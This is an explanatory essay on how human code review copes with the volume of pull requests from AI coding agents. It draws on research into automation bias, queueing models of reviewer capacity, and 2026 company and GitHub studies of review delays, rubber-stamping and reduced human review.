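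This worry predates coding agents. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a process leaves people to watch for its rare failures, a job they do badly. Vigilance experiments since the 1940s have found that people who watch for rare signals miss more of them as time passes, often within half an hour. The comparison to code review is rough, because reading code is more varied than watching a dial and reviewers can take breaks.

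A long run of good changes can make a reviewer less attentive even if she never gets tired. If an agent's last fifty pull requests seemed fine, she will expect the next one to be fine too and read it faster. When nothing goes wrong, she concludes that reading faster is safe. But if 5% of the agent's changes were faulty, it would still produce fifty good ones in a row about 8% of the time. Some of the fifty may also have had faults that she missed and won't discover until they cause trouble.

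Polished code makes this worse. Clumsy names or missing tests used to suggest that an author had been careless, but an agent's code can look tidy whether or not it is right. GitHub warns reviewers about code that passes every test but is still wrong, such as code with an off-by-one error in page counts, like the web shop's bug. Reviewers say they know that passing tests aren't enough. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, only 15% said they would trust an AI's difficult logic because the tests passed, whereas 53% said they would trust a human author's reasoning.

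Under time pressure, reading the code is the easiest part of a review to skip. The project requires someone to approve the pull request, and colleagues will notice if nobody does, but they can't see whether the reviewer read the code first.

Adding reviewers may not help if each relies on the others. Suppose two reviewers would each catch 80% of faults when working alone, and their misses are independent. If both stay as careful when working together, only 4% of faults get past them. But if each relaxes and catches only 50%, then 25% get past, more than the 20% that one careful reviewer would miss. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues found in flight simulations that adding a second crew member did not eliminate automation bias.

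Holding people accountable has had mixed results. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots in 1998, telling them they would be accountable made no significant difference, but pilots who felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. In a later experiment, students showed less automation bias when researchers held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. If this carries over to code review, putting a reviewer's name on an approval may do little unless she feels responsible for getting it right.

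### Repeated code and friendly comments

GitHub treats easy approval as the main danger of agent pull requests. As evidence, it cites a 2026 paper by Huang, Chen and colleagues. *More Code, Less Reuse* found that agents repeated existing code more than people did, while reviewers reacted more neutrally or positively to agents' pull requests than to people's.

To measure repetition, Huang and colleagues used a model that converts each function into a list of numbers, so that functions that do similar things get similar numbers even if their wording differs. They compared every new function in a pull request with the functions already in the repository and used the highest similarity as the pull request's score. Scores averaged 0.287 for agents' pull requests and 0.153 for people's, across 617 pull requests, all from the crewAI repository.

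Part of this gap may come from the scoring method. A pull request gets the score of its most repetitive function, so one that adds more functions is more likely to score high. If each new function had a 10% chance of duplicating something, a pull request with ten new functions would have a 65% chance of containing at least one duplicate. Huang and colleagues don't adjust for the number of new functions.

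Huang and colleagues then ran an emotion classifier on people's comments from a wider set of 3,858 pull requests in popular Python projects. Comments on agents' work scored higher than comments on people's work for neutrality, joy and sadness, and lower for anger, disgust, fear and surprise. They suggest that agents' code looks so plausible that reviewers "may lower their vigilance".

The study doesn't test this explanation, because it doesn't check whether reviewers missed the repeated code or whether the repetitive pull requests were the ones with friendly comments. Reviewers may have less reason to get angry with a bot, and a comment like "rename this" is neutral however carefully the reviewer read the code. The classifier was also built for general English, so it may misclassify technical comments. GitHub goes further than the paper by claiming that reviewers "actually feel better about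 approving" agents' code, although nobody measured how reviewers felt about approving it.

Many reviewers know that agents duplicate code. Of the 158 respondents who told Rahman and colleagues that AI-written changes were harder to approve, 27% mentioned duplication, needless complexity or similar maintenance problems. But Farrag found no robust sign that reviewers point to existing code more often when they comment on agents' work, as would be expected if agents repeat more code and reviewers notice. Reviewers may be missing the duplicates, or crewAI may be unusual.

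### Experiments with labels and planted faults

The few experiments that have told people a machine wrote the code mostly did not find that this made them more lenient. More leniency would be expected if people rubber-stamp code because a machine wrote it.

The largest study, *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026), was an experiment with 385 developers. Complex code led them to accept more incorrect revisions, but an AI label did not. This suggests that reviewers rely on the suggested code when it is hard to check, whoever wrote it.

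Rahman and colleagues describe two smaller studies that suggest people are more cautious when they believe a machine wrote the code. In one, by Huang, Leach and colleagues (a different Huang), 37 students accepted pull requests slightly less often when the label named a machine as the author. In the other, by Tang and colleagues, 28 students had to check and repair AI-generated code, and those who knew its source put more effort into some kinds of checking and did better.

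In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each. The code came from two open-source projects, in versions that predate ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, but the researchers labelled some passages as the output of a fictional AI tool. Some participants saw a given passage with the label and others saw it without. Participants spent up to 60% longer looking at labelled passages, with the biggest difference in complex code. The researchers judged thoroughness by how far participants' eyes jumped between points, and this distance was about the same with or without the label.

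The extra time doesn't necessarily mean closer checking. Each label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used it in their review, so they may have spent some of the time comparing the prompt with the code. Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but didn't count how many the participants found. The study also left out tests, so it doesn't show whether passing tests make people careless.

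In an experiment in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers reviewed programs with or without an automated review to help them. According to *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the automated reviews changed where developers looked and led them to report a larger number of minor issues but not of serious ones. Developers also didn't finish faster or feel more confident. This fits the idea that reviewers focus on what an automated review flags, though it doesn't show that this made them miss serious faults.

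Splitting a large change into smaller ones is a common suggestion for keeping reviewers attentive. *The effects of change-decomposition on code review* (di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 28 developers, before coding agents existed. When changes were split into logical parts, reviewers made fewer false reports but didn't find more defects.

None of these experiments measured how often reviewers catch a serious fault in a complete pull request from a coding agent. They are also poorly suited to observing rubber-stamping, because hardly anyone will approve code without reading it while an eye tracker records them. The participants had only a few files to review and no other work, whereas David may have had thirty notifications and his own work to finish.

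### How a team could find out

A team could test its reviewers by planting faults in real pull requests without telling them, much as airport security adds images of weapons to X-ray scans. Planting faults is the only method here that varies what the change contains, which the definition of rubber-stamping requires.

Planted faults should be obvious, since a careful reviewer can miss a subtle one. Suppose an attentive reviewer notices a deleted test 90% of the time. If misses are independent, she would miss three in a row only one time in a thousand, so a reviewer who misses three is very probably not looking. But a reviewer who catches deleted tests may still miss a difficult bug. Planted faults also take up reviewers' time, and someone must make sure that none reaches customers. Reviewers may resent being tested, and may read more carefully for a while once they know about it, so the results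 could look better than their usual work.

Asking a second person to review a sample of approved changes is safer but less precise. If 5% of changes are faulty, a sample of 50 will contain two or three faulty ones, and the first reviewer may have missed those through an honest mistake. Careful reviewers also disagree a lot. Maintainers in METR's study rejected 32% of the human fixes that their own projects had already merged, so a team that treated every disagreement as a sign of rubber-stamping would accuse many people unfairly. Each second review also takes about as long as a proper first one.

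Comparing approval time with the size of the change is a much easier way to look for rubber-stamping. GitHub's guide sets out ten minutes of checks for an agent pull request, and nobody can read 800 new lines in one minute. But a fast approval doesn't prove that the reviewer skipped the code, because the 800 lines might be an automatic renaming, or she might have read them earlier in her own editor. At Bashi AI, each new commit cancelled earlier approvals. Under a rule like that, a reviewer who has studied the code for an hour may need to approve it again seconds after a routine update. A slow approval doesn't prove careful review either, because a pull request can sit open in a browser tab all afternoon, and reviewers who know that someone is timing them can wait before they approve.

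A team can also look for problems after the merge. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) checked, at one company, whether the same author opened a bug fix in the same repository within seven days. Authors opened these fixes about 5 percentage points more often after pull requests labelled as AI work. But they also opened pull requests for new features about 5 points more often, so they seem to have been busier in general. After adjusting for this, the increase in bug fixes was only 0.3 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.78).

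This is mildly reassuring, though the study itself calls the result only suggestive. It couldn't tell whether a fix concerned the same files as the earlier change, and it didn't count fixes by other people. An unread change may also contain no faults, or faults that take longer than a week or two to surface. (The result over 14 days was similar.)

### Was review always a formality?

Some people think code review was already a pretence and agents have merely exposed it. In *Code review is theater now*, Bristowe quotes the software engineer Jez Humble as saying that reviews and approvals "have always involved a lot of theater". Bristowe works for Octopus Deploy, which sells deployment software, and he wants teams to rely on automated checks in the deployment process instead of review.

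Some evidence supports this. Most changes at Google got no comment beyond the approval, reviewers found few serious bugs, and many open-source projects didn't review everything. Some of those approvals were surely rubber stamps, but an approval without comment can also be like Anna's.

In the open-source projects that Beller and colleagues studied, most review comments led to a change in the code. A reviewer who rubber-stamps a change doesn't ask for improvements first, so this finding doesn't fit the stronger claim that review was always mostly for show. Components whose reviewers took little part also tended to have more defects after release, although that link may have other causes.

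Bodkin and colleagues also found that reviewers now leave fewer comments per thousand lines than they used to. The earlier comments are strong evidence that someone was reading the code then, but the decline doesn't prove that reviewers are now rubber-stamping.

Bristowe's position is milder than his title suggests. He thinks review worked well enough when a team merged a handful of pull requests a day, and that it is still good for sharing knowledge and catching design problems. He objects to treating one person's approval as the last defence against every bug, especially when agents produce changes faster than that person can read them.

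## Review capacity: when reviewers become the bottleneck

Review capacity is the number of changes a group of reviewers can examine to a stated standard in a given time. When agents submit changes faster than that, either the changes wait or the standard drops.

### Slow steps and bottlenecks

A bottleneck is the step whose capacity limits the output of the whole process, and it isn't always the slowest one. Suppose the web shop's automated tests take two hours, but the CI system can test 50 changes at once, or 200 in an eight-hour day. A review takes 48 minutes, and the team has time for ten a day. The tests take longer, but review is the bottleneck if developers and agents produce more than ten changes a day. Faster tests would get each change to customers a little sooner, but the team would still release only ten a day.

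*The Final Bottleneck* points out that before agents, changes often sat in review queues even though writing them usually took longer than reviewing them. In *The Code Review Bottleneck Is You*, Danjou (2026) agrees that writing code was the bottleneck for decades and argues that review is now. His company, Mergify, sells tools for merging code, so he has a commercial interest in that claim.

### How waiting grows near the limit

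The arrival rate (λ) is the number of pull requests that arrive each day, and the service rate (μ) is the number reviewers can handle each day. Utilisation (λ ÷ μ) is the share of reviewers' available time spent reviewing.

Little's law, L = λW, relates the average number of open pull requests (L) to the rate at which they arrive (λ) and the average time from opening to decision (W). If eight arrive each day and each stays open for half a day, four are open on average. The law holds for almost any queue whose length is stable over time.

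Finding W requires a model of the queue. The simplest standard one gives W = 1/(μ − λ). For a team that can handle 10 pull requests a day, it produces these results:

| Pull requests arriving a day | Utilisation | Average time to a decision | Average number open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 80% | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 2 days | 19 |
| 10 or more | 100% or more | No stable value | No stable value |

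Going from 8 a day to 9.5 is an increase of less than a fifth, but it quadruples the average time because work arrives unevenly. Reviewers with nothing to do on a quiet morning can't save that time for the afternoon, when six pull requests arrive together. At 10 a day, they have no spare time to recover from a busy spell, so the queue never settles. At 12 a day, it grows by two every day, and after twenty working days about 40 more pull requests are open.

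Danjou's figures from Mergify show that its engineers each produced 1.7 pull requests per working day in 2025 and were on pace for 2.7 in 2026, a rise of 59%. Growth like this could easily make reviewers a bottleneck. If a team that can review 10 pull requests a day saw arrivals grow at the same rate, from 6 a day to about 9.5, its average time to a decision would rise from a quarter of a day to roughly two days.

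### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that pull requests arrive at random and independently, at a constant average rate. It treats the team as a single reviewer who handles one pull request at a time. It assumes that review times vary widely, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. It also assumes that each pull request gets one review and that nobody withdraws a pull request while it waits.

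None of these assumptions holds in practice. Agents' work can arrive in bursts, which lengthens the wait for review. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) describes one account that opened 12 pull requests in under three hours on Apache DataFusion, an open-source project Lamb helps maintain. Revisions also use capacity. If a third of pull requests need a second full review, 8 new ones a day require nearly 11 reviews, more than the example team can do.

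Other departures from the model shorten the wait. Reviewers may work late when the queue is long or take the quickest reviews first, and some authors give up waiting. If every review took the same time, the average wait before a review started would be half as long. The formula therefore predicts a particular team's delays poorly, but it correctly shows that delays rise steeply as reviewers' workload approaches their capacity.

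### How far faster coding can speed delivery

Even if no queue forms, faster coding speeds up only part of the work. Amdahl's law, from computing, gives the overall speedup as 1/((1 − p) + p/s), where p is the improved part's share of the original time and s is how many times faster that part becomes.

If a change takes ten working hours from request to release, and four of those are spent writing code, an agent that writes the code ten times as fast cuts the four hours to 24 minutes. The total falls to 6.4 hours, which makes delivery about 1.6 times as fast. Even if writing the code took no time, delivery would be only about 1.7 times as fast.

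This calculation assumes that the other six hours stay the same. If review and waiting used to take two of those hours and now take 5.6, the change takes ten hours again and the team is no faster.

### The bottleneck argument

The argument that agents will cause growing review delays has four premises:

1. Agents increase the number of changes that need review.
2. The effort of reviewing each change doesn't fall enough to compensate.
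3. Teams can't add reviewers fast enough.
4. Reviewers keep examining changes to the same standard.

If all four hold, changes eventually arrive faster than reviewers can handle them, and delays grow. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* predicted that if people can't review code as quickly as Claude generates it, "human review will become the bottleneck to AI development". It also said that human code review had already become a bottleneck inside Anthropic, but gave no figures for waiting times or queue lengths.

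Anthropic calls this a sign of Amdahl's law, which is slightly misleading. Amdahl's law would limit the gain even if reviewers were idle half the day, whereas a bottleneck means they have run out of capacity. Review could also limit how fast Anthropic merges code without limiting AI development. If experiments have to wait for computer chips, for example, merging their code sooner won't produce results faster.

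### More output

Agents are producing far more pull requests, according to GitHub's figures. In September 2026, agents wrote the first draft of 110 million pull requests, about six times as many as in March, and their share of all pull requests rose from 17% to over 40% (EconoTimes, *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests*, 2026). That implies about 18 million in March, which is consistent with the "over 17 million" in Wallstreetcn's *AI Agents Arrive, GitHub Is "Swamped"* (2026). The Wallstreetcn article puts September 2025 at about 4 million. If these counts use the same definition, the number grew more than 25-fold in a year.

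The share visible to outsiders is smaller. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) sampled 1,990 recent public pull requests in late November and found an agent's mark on 17.8%. Amplifying treats its counts as minimums because it can't see private repositories or unmarked work. The share in its sample was 21% a month earlier, but the apparent drop may not be real. Over roughly the same period, its weekly count for Google's Jules fell from about 27,000 to 9, which looks more like a detection fault than a collapse in use.

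Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026, and Google says that AI generates 75% of its new code. Both figures are self-reported, and both companies sell coding agents. These shares also don't measure how much code there is to review, because AI could write 80% of a company's code without the total growing. Anthropic also says that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It accepts that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but the figure is more relevant to review capacity because extra code adds to reviewers' reading whether or not it is useful.

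GitHub's totals probably exaggerate the review load on existing teams. About 55% of all commits since June 2026 came from new repositories, according to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026). Many of these repositories may be personal projects whose code nobody was going to review.

Teams can also refuse to produce or accept the extra changes. *The Final Bottleneck* recommends limiting what comes in, citing Pi, an open-source project that automatically closes pull requests from people it doesn't yet trust. Such limits may sacrifice less value than they seem to. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani cites data from the analytics company GitClear in which roughly four times as much code came with only about a tenth more delivered value. Some of even that gain may be due to stronger developers using AI more.

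An open-source project can't control how many strangers send it code, whereas a company can tell its developers to start fewer agents. On DataFusion, the number of accounts opening their first pull request each month more than tripled between June and October 2026. Open pull requests rose from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October. The project can close pull requests unread, but it will lose some good contributions.

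### Less effort per change

When output triples, review time per change has to fall by two-thirds for utilisation to stay the same. Smaller savings can still shorten waits a lot when reviewers are near capacity. If the team that receives 9.5 pull requests a day cuts its review time by 10%, its capacity rises from 10 to 11.1 a day, and the average time to a decision falls from two days to about 0.6.

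AI reviewers are the most obvious way to save effort. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) cites a report in which 80% of pull requests received no human comments when AI review was on. The report comes from Qodo, which sells an AI review tool. The 80% figure doesn't show how much time people saved, because they may have read the code without commenting or stopped reading it.

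Chowdhury and colleagues found that projects in their sample merged 45% of agent pull requests with comments only from AI reviewers and 68% of those with comments only from people. They conclude that AI reviewers can't effectively replace people. The comparison is weak evidence for that, because maintainers may ignore pull requests they don't want, leaving only the AI's comments.

Anthropic's experience suggests that AI review alone doesn't save enough effort. An AI reviewer checks every change proposed at the company, but the company still describes human review as a bottleneck. Lamb says that much AI-generated code works but solves the wrong problem, or treats a symptom and leaves the cause. Reviewers need to know the project to notice this, and a tidier diff doesn't help them notice it much faster.

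### More reviewers

In October 2025, GitHub planned to expand its computing capacity tenfold, and by February 2026 it had decided that it needed to design for thirty times its scale (GitHub, 2026). Software teams can't add reviewers like that. On most teams, according to Danjou, only one or two senior engineers are trusted to review certain parts of the code, so extra pull requests go to the same people.

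Specialisation also lengthens the queue. If two reviewers can each handle five pull requests a day and share the eight that arrive daily, a decision takes just over half a day on average. If each knows only half the code and receives four a day, the average rises to 1/(5 − 4), or one day, although the total work and capacity are the same.

Agents free up the people who used to write the code, so it seems a mistake to treat the number of reviewers as fixed.

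At Google in 2016, the median developer spent 2.6 hours a week on review. If that developer moved ten hours a week from writing code to reviewing it, review time would rise to 12.6 hours, nearly five times as much. Even with Anthropic's eightfold increase in code, someone who started at Google's median would need only about 21 hours a week for review, if time per line stayed the same. Anthropic expects its staff to eventually stop writing code and only review it.

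But people may not use the time that way. Danjou, who runs seven Claude sessions in parallel, warns that people who work like this produce more but review worse. Developers who no longer write code may also lose the familiarity with it that helps them review well.

### The same standard

Reviewers can keep delays from growing by reviewing less carefully, and little in the process prevents this. Suppose 15 pull requests a day reach the team that can properly review 10. If reviewers still spend 48 minutes on each, the backlog grows by five a day. If they spend 24 minutes, they can handle 20 a day, and the average time to a decision is 1/(20 − 15), or 0.2 days. The average was 0.5 days when only 8 a day arrived and reviewers read carefully, so a manager who tracked only waiting times would think that review had improved.

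The team could also exempt half the changes from review. The remaining 7.5 a day would each get the full 48 minutes and take 0.4 days on average, while the exempt ones wouldn't wait.

Across GitHub, agents' pull requests haven't become slower to merge. @IT reports that people merged 83% of them within two weeks in February 2026 and 90% in September, while the figure for other pull requests stayed at about 86%. Better agents and more personal projects could explain the rise, but so could less careful review. Within companies, there are signs of delay. ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa* reports that agents' changes wait over five times as long for review as others, based on data from the analytics company LinearB.

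Many projects avoid the wait by merging changes without review by a second person. Amplifying examined 268 agent pull requests merged in July and August 2026, all from repositories that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars. In 56% of them, no person other than the author had reviewed the change. Devin's pull requests took a median of 1.8 hours to merge with a human review and 20 minutes without one, though the unreviewed changes may also have been simpler.

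A team can deliberately lower its review standard for some changes. Danjou would automatically merge routine updates that pass their checks, spot-check restructuring, and save close reading for changes that alter behaviour or are hard to undo. Lamb used to feel he owed every contributor a proper review, but DataFusion now tries to match reviewers' effort to the effort the author seems to have made. With explicit rules like these, colleagues at least know which changes got less attention, which they can't tell from the approvals when an overloaded reviewer starts to skim.

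## What happened in companies when agents raised output

In company data from 2026, changes waited longer for review, and people gave some of them less attention. One study followed a single firm that told its engineers to double their output, and another compared hundreds of firms before and after they adopted AI. A study of public GitHub projects looked at whether the extra code ended up in finished software.

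### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company emailed its engineers a goal of doubling their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The company would track merged pull requests per engineer per month, and it paid for unlimited use of Cursor and Claude Code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* follows 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026, using records of 196,212 pull requests and logs of when each developer used the tools. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

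Early adopters of AI were already opening far more pull requests than their colleagues before they adopted it, so the researchers couldn't just compare users with non-users. They used a staggered difference-in-differences design, which compares each developer with her own past and then removes whatever changed for her colleagues at the same time. For example, a developer might go from 20 pull requests a month to 26 after she starts using AI, a rise of 30%. If colleagues whose AI use hasn't changed go from 20 to 22 over the same months, a rise of 10%, the estimated effect of AI is an increase of about 18% (1.30 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 1.18). The design is "staggered" because developers started using AI at different times, which makes it harder to mistake a one-off event at the company for an effect of AI.

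The comparison is fair only if both groups would have changed the same way without AI. Developers' output was flat in the months before they adopted AI, which supports this assumption. But developers who decided to work harder in the same month they started using AI would still distort the result.

In the researchers' main estimate, developers opened 1.46 times as many pull requests at April 2026 levels of AI use as they would have without it. About 12% came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with use. The size of the effect is uncertain. The simplest method gives an average effect of 42%, while two stricter ones give 14% and 18%, neither of which is significant at the 5% level.

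Reviewers had to handle the extra pull requests, whatever caused them. The average active developer opened 21 a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. The company also had more active developers by then, so its total rose 3.1 times. Over the same period, the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share written by AI, by the company's own labels, rose from almost none to about 90%.

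### Who reviewed the extra changes

The number of developers who reviewed code grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many pull requests to deal with. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The researchers also separated reviews in which a person wrote a comment from silent approvals. Commented reviews fell from about 39% of pull requests to 21%, while silent approvals stayed at roughly half. The amount of reviewing still increased greatly because there were more pull requests. The table shows this increase with the company's early volume set at 100 pull requests. Its later column multiplies the shares by the 3.1-fold growth, so those figures are approximate.

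| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human approval without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People at the company reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, and the number of reviews with comments rose by two-thirds. But the number of pull requests that nobody reviewed grew ninefold. To keep commenting on the same share of pull requests, reviewers would have needed to comment on 121 instead of 65.

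The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comments roughly doubled. Three a month is far less than a full-time workload, so the limit was probably that reviewers had other work and nobody had given them more time for reviewing. Some may also have had less to say because an AI reviewer had already raised the same points, in which case the fall in the share of reviews with comments overstates the loss of attention.

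These review figures are a before-and-after comparison without the control group used for output, so they can't show how much of the shift came from the extra volume. AI reviewers were becoming more common anyway, and the company might have used them even if output had stayed the same.

Merging at the company also slowed down before it sped up. The 90th percentile of the time from first commit to merge rose through 2025 to a peak of about 66 hours, then fell in early 2026. For pull requests with a commented human review, it rose from 63 hours before the volume grew to a peak of about 114, and was still around 73 in 2026. The overall figure fell because fewer changes went through this kind of review.

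### Why flat reverts don't settle quality

The company's merge rate and revert rate both stayed roughly flat, which the researchers treat as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That is fair, but quality could easily have got worse without changing either rate much.

The merge rate is the weaker evidence of the two, since reviewers who look less closely will merge more bad changes. The reported rate also drifted down from 91% to 85%, so the share of pull requests that weren't merged rose from 9% to 15%.

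Reverts are more informative because they don't depend on the reviewer's first decision, but the study measured them as a share of all pull requests. If a company goes from 2 reverts in 100 pull requests to 6 in 300, the rate stays the same while customers experience three times as many failed changes. The researchers estimate that at April 2026 levels of AI use, each developer opened 1.4 times as many reverts and 1.8 times as many pull requests overall, so the revert rate fell even though the number of reverts rose.

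A revert rate is also too insensitive to show much of what reviewers do. Suppose 2% of pull requests are reverts, and reviews with comments prevent one revert for every 100 pull requests they cover. Cutting those reviews from 39% to 21% of pull requests would raise the revert rate from 2% to 2.18%, or 18 more reverts in every 10,000 pull requests. That increase would be hard to see on a chart. Studies from before agents found that reviewers caught few serious bugs, so an effect this small is plausible.

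Teams can also repair a faulty change with another pull request instead of reverting it, and agents make this easy. At April 2026 levels of use, developers opened an estimated 2.6 times as many bug fixes, a faster rise than for pull requests overall. This might be good news if developers were working through a backlog of old bugs, but the researchers had no records from the company's issue tracker, so they couldn't tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones made by agents. Their check on authors' follow-up fixes found no clear sign of extra faults, but it was too coarse to settle the question.

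Some harms of weaker review, such as a team's gradual loss of understanding, may take longer to appear than the study lasted. The company also began automatically approving some changes only near the end of the study.

The rates may also have stayed flat because AI reviewers caught the faults people would have caught. The study can't show whether this happened or whether faults got through and haven't been found yet.

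### Several hundred firms

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used data from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineers' work. Chen and Stratton also used a staggered difference-in-differences design, but compared firms instead of individual developers. According to TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard*, they used direct records of tool use and each firm's GitHub activity to work out when it started using AI. They dated the adoption of assistants, which complete people's own code, separately from the adoption of agents.

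Published figures from the paper differ partly because it has gone through several versions. Press reports in October 2026, including Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026) and UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, used data up to March. A revision on 14 November extended the data to August. The new figures given here are second-hand, from Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026), and the paper itself has not been peer reviewed.

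| After a firm adopted agents | Version reported in October | November revision, according to Woodruff |
|---|---|---|
| Firms in the data | 718 | 655 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Delay | +49%, from submission to merge | +56.1%, from submission to approval |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |
| Completed work | No significant change | +13.7% in resolved issues, borderline significance |

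Some summaries have mixed these numbers up. The opening bullet points of TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* give 49% as the rise in comments, but the body of the article gives it as the rise in time. The body is right, because the average time it reports rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days, which is a 49% increase.

The revised estimate is that firms resolved 13.7% more issues (tasks recorded in a system such as Jira), with 35.7% more pull requests. In October, the headlines were that agents produced more code but no more finished software. The earlier version had failed to detect a change in finished work, which didn't prove there was none. A modest gain now looks more likely than none, though the evidence is still weak. Bigger tasks don't seem to explain why pull requests rose more than finished work, since UA.News reports that the earlier version found no change in the size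 or complexity of tasks.

The delays are much clearer. In the revision, pull requests waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, and reviews took 58.5% longer. There were also 35.7% more pull requests, and they stayed open 56.1% longer, so Little's law implies that about 2.1 times as many (1.36 × 1.56) were awaiting approval at any moment. Vendor data also suggest delays. ETN reports LinearB's finding that even the best-performing organisations merged only 79% of agents' pull requests within 30 days, compared with 92% of people's.

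### Did reviewers read harder?

Two days before he wrote about the revision, Woodruff argued that most teams respond to large amounts of agent code by rubber-stamping it. The new figures changed his mind, and he now thinks the typical firm responds by "reading harder" and that reviews are a bottleneck because reviewers are doing their job.

In the October version, the share of pull requests that a reviewer sent back for changes nearly doubled. In the revision, work on reviewing rose by an estimated 43.4% while work on coding fell by 22.7%, so firms moved people's time towards review. The number of bug reports per developer didn't change significantly.

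But the same figures suggest that reviewers didn't spend much more effort on each change. If review work rose by 43.4% and pull requests by 35.7%, the work per pull request rose by only about 6%. Lines of code rose by 44%, so the work per line stayed about the same. (Dividing separate estimates like this is only roughly valid for averages across firms.) The 58.5% increase in review time probably came largely from waiting for revisions rather than from reading.

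The rise in comments may not come from people either. Infobae reports that AI tools wrote 23% of review comments. If the comment counts include these, and firms had almost none before they adopted agents, a 35% rise in comments per pull request would mean a rise of only 3% or 4% in human comments. Human reviewers at these firms seem to have roughly maintained their effort per change.

Woodruff also attributes the gap between extra pull requests and extra finished work to problems that reviewers caught. Such problems surely explain some of the gap, but it could also include changes still in the queue, tasks that now take several pull requests instead of one, and work that nobody recorded as a task. He acknowledges that firms that pay for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than most, and that counting bug reports is a poor substitute for counting outages. One of the 21 people Chen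 and Stratton interviewed described outages caused by AI-generated code, after which the company required a senior engineer to approve all such code.

### More code than releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied GitHub developers across three generations of coding tools. The first, which suggests code as the developer types, raised commits by 40%. Agents that write and edit code alongside the developer brought the cumulative gain to 140%, and agents that take a task and work on their own brought it to 180%. The number of projects rose by about 50% and releases by about 30%. In four app marketplaces, the researchers found moderately more new apps but no increase in total use.

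Press accounts of this paper differ even more widely.

| Source | Increase in code | Increase in releases |
|---|---|---|
| The paper's abstract | 180% more commits | 30% |
| Infobae's *Por qué la IA acelera tu trabajo pero no tu empresa* (2026) | 240% more code changes a week | 30% |
| LeadDev | 741% more code | 20% |

Part of the confusion is over what each figure counts. Hyrax's *Code Writes Itself. Review Doesn't. The MIT/Wharton Numbers* (2026), a vendor's blog post, explains that the 741% refers to lines of code written with autonomous agents. Lines can grow much faster than commits if each commit gets longer. Hyrax gives a sample of more than 100,000 developers and Infobae gives more than 500,000, so the two may have used different versions of the paper. The 180% and 30% figures are safer to cite because the abstract contains neither the 240% nor the 741%.

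Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a "weak-link" model, in which human work limits what the extra code can achieve. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. The elasticity measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, while at high values more of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

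A simplified version of such a model shows how much an elasticity of 0.25 limits output. Let *A* be the amount of coding and *H* the amount of human work around it, such as review, both set to 1 at the start. With equal weights, output is (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3), where the elasticity determines the exponent of −3. Raising *A* by 180%, to 2.8, raises output by 24%. Even unlimited coding would raise it by only 26%. If human work also grew by half, output would rise by 80%. The equal weights are an assumption, but under them a team near this limit gains far more from additional review than from a better coding agent.

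One weak step can reduce quality as well as speed. Infobae illustrates this with the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory. If a product depends on five steps and each goes right 90% of the time, the product comes out right 59% of the time. If AI improves four of the steps to 99%, but the extra volume overwhelms reviewers and their step falls to 60%, the product comes out right 57.6% of the time, slightly less often than before.

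The release figures don't prove that review is what limits releases, because deciding what to build, testing it and publishing it could also slow them. Release counts also understate progress when a project publishes on a schedule, since three times as many commits may only make each monthly release bigger. Quartz (2026) notes that code written today may reach users months later and that the study leaves out companies' internal software.

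The figures don't obviously support Infobae's suggestion that the drag should be greater inside companies, where there are more controls. Releases on GitHub rose about a sixth as much as commits, while resolved issues in Chen and Stratton's firms rose more than a third as much as pull requests. These measures are too different for a firm conclusion, but they give no sign that companies waste more of the additional code.

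### Why one company kept pace

The company with the target nearly doubled its output per developer and had recovered much of its speed by early 2026. The average firm in Chen and Stratton's data added about a third more pull requests and took 56% longer to approve them.

The biggest difference is probably that the company stopped requiring a person to review every pull request. If it had still required this in April 2026, human reviewers would have had nearly 50% more to review. AI reviewed 84% of the company's pull requests, and towards the end the company also approved some changes automatically. Most of Chen and Stratton's firms had AI review tools too (79.1% in the revised Jellyfish data), but that figure doesn't show how many changes the tools reviewed or whether they could approve any. If a person still has to approve every change, the queue can stay almost as long as it was before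 AI review.

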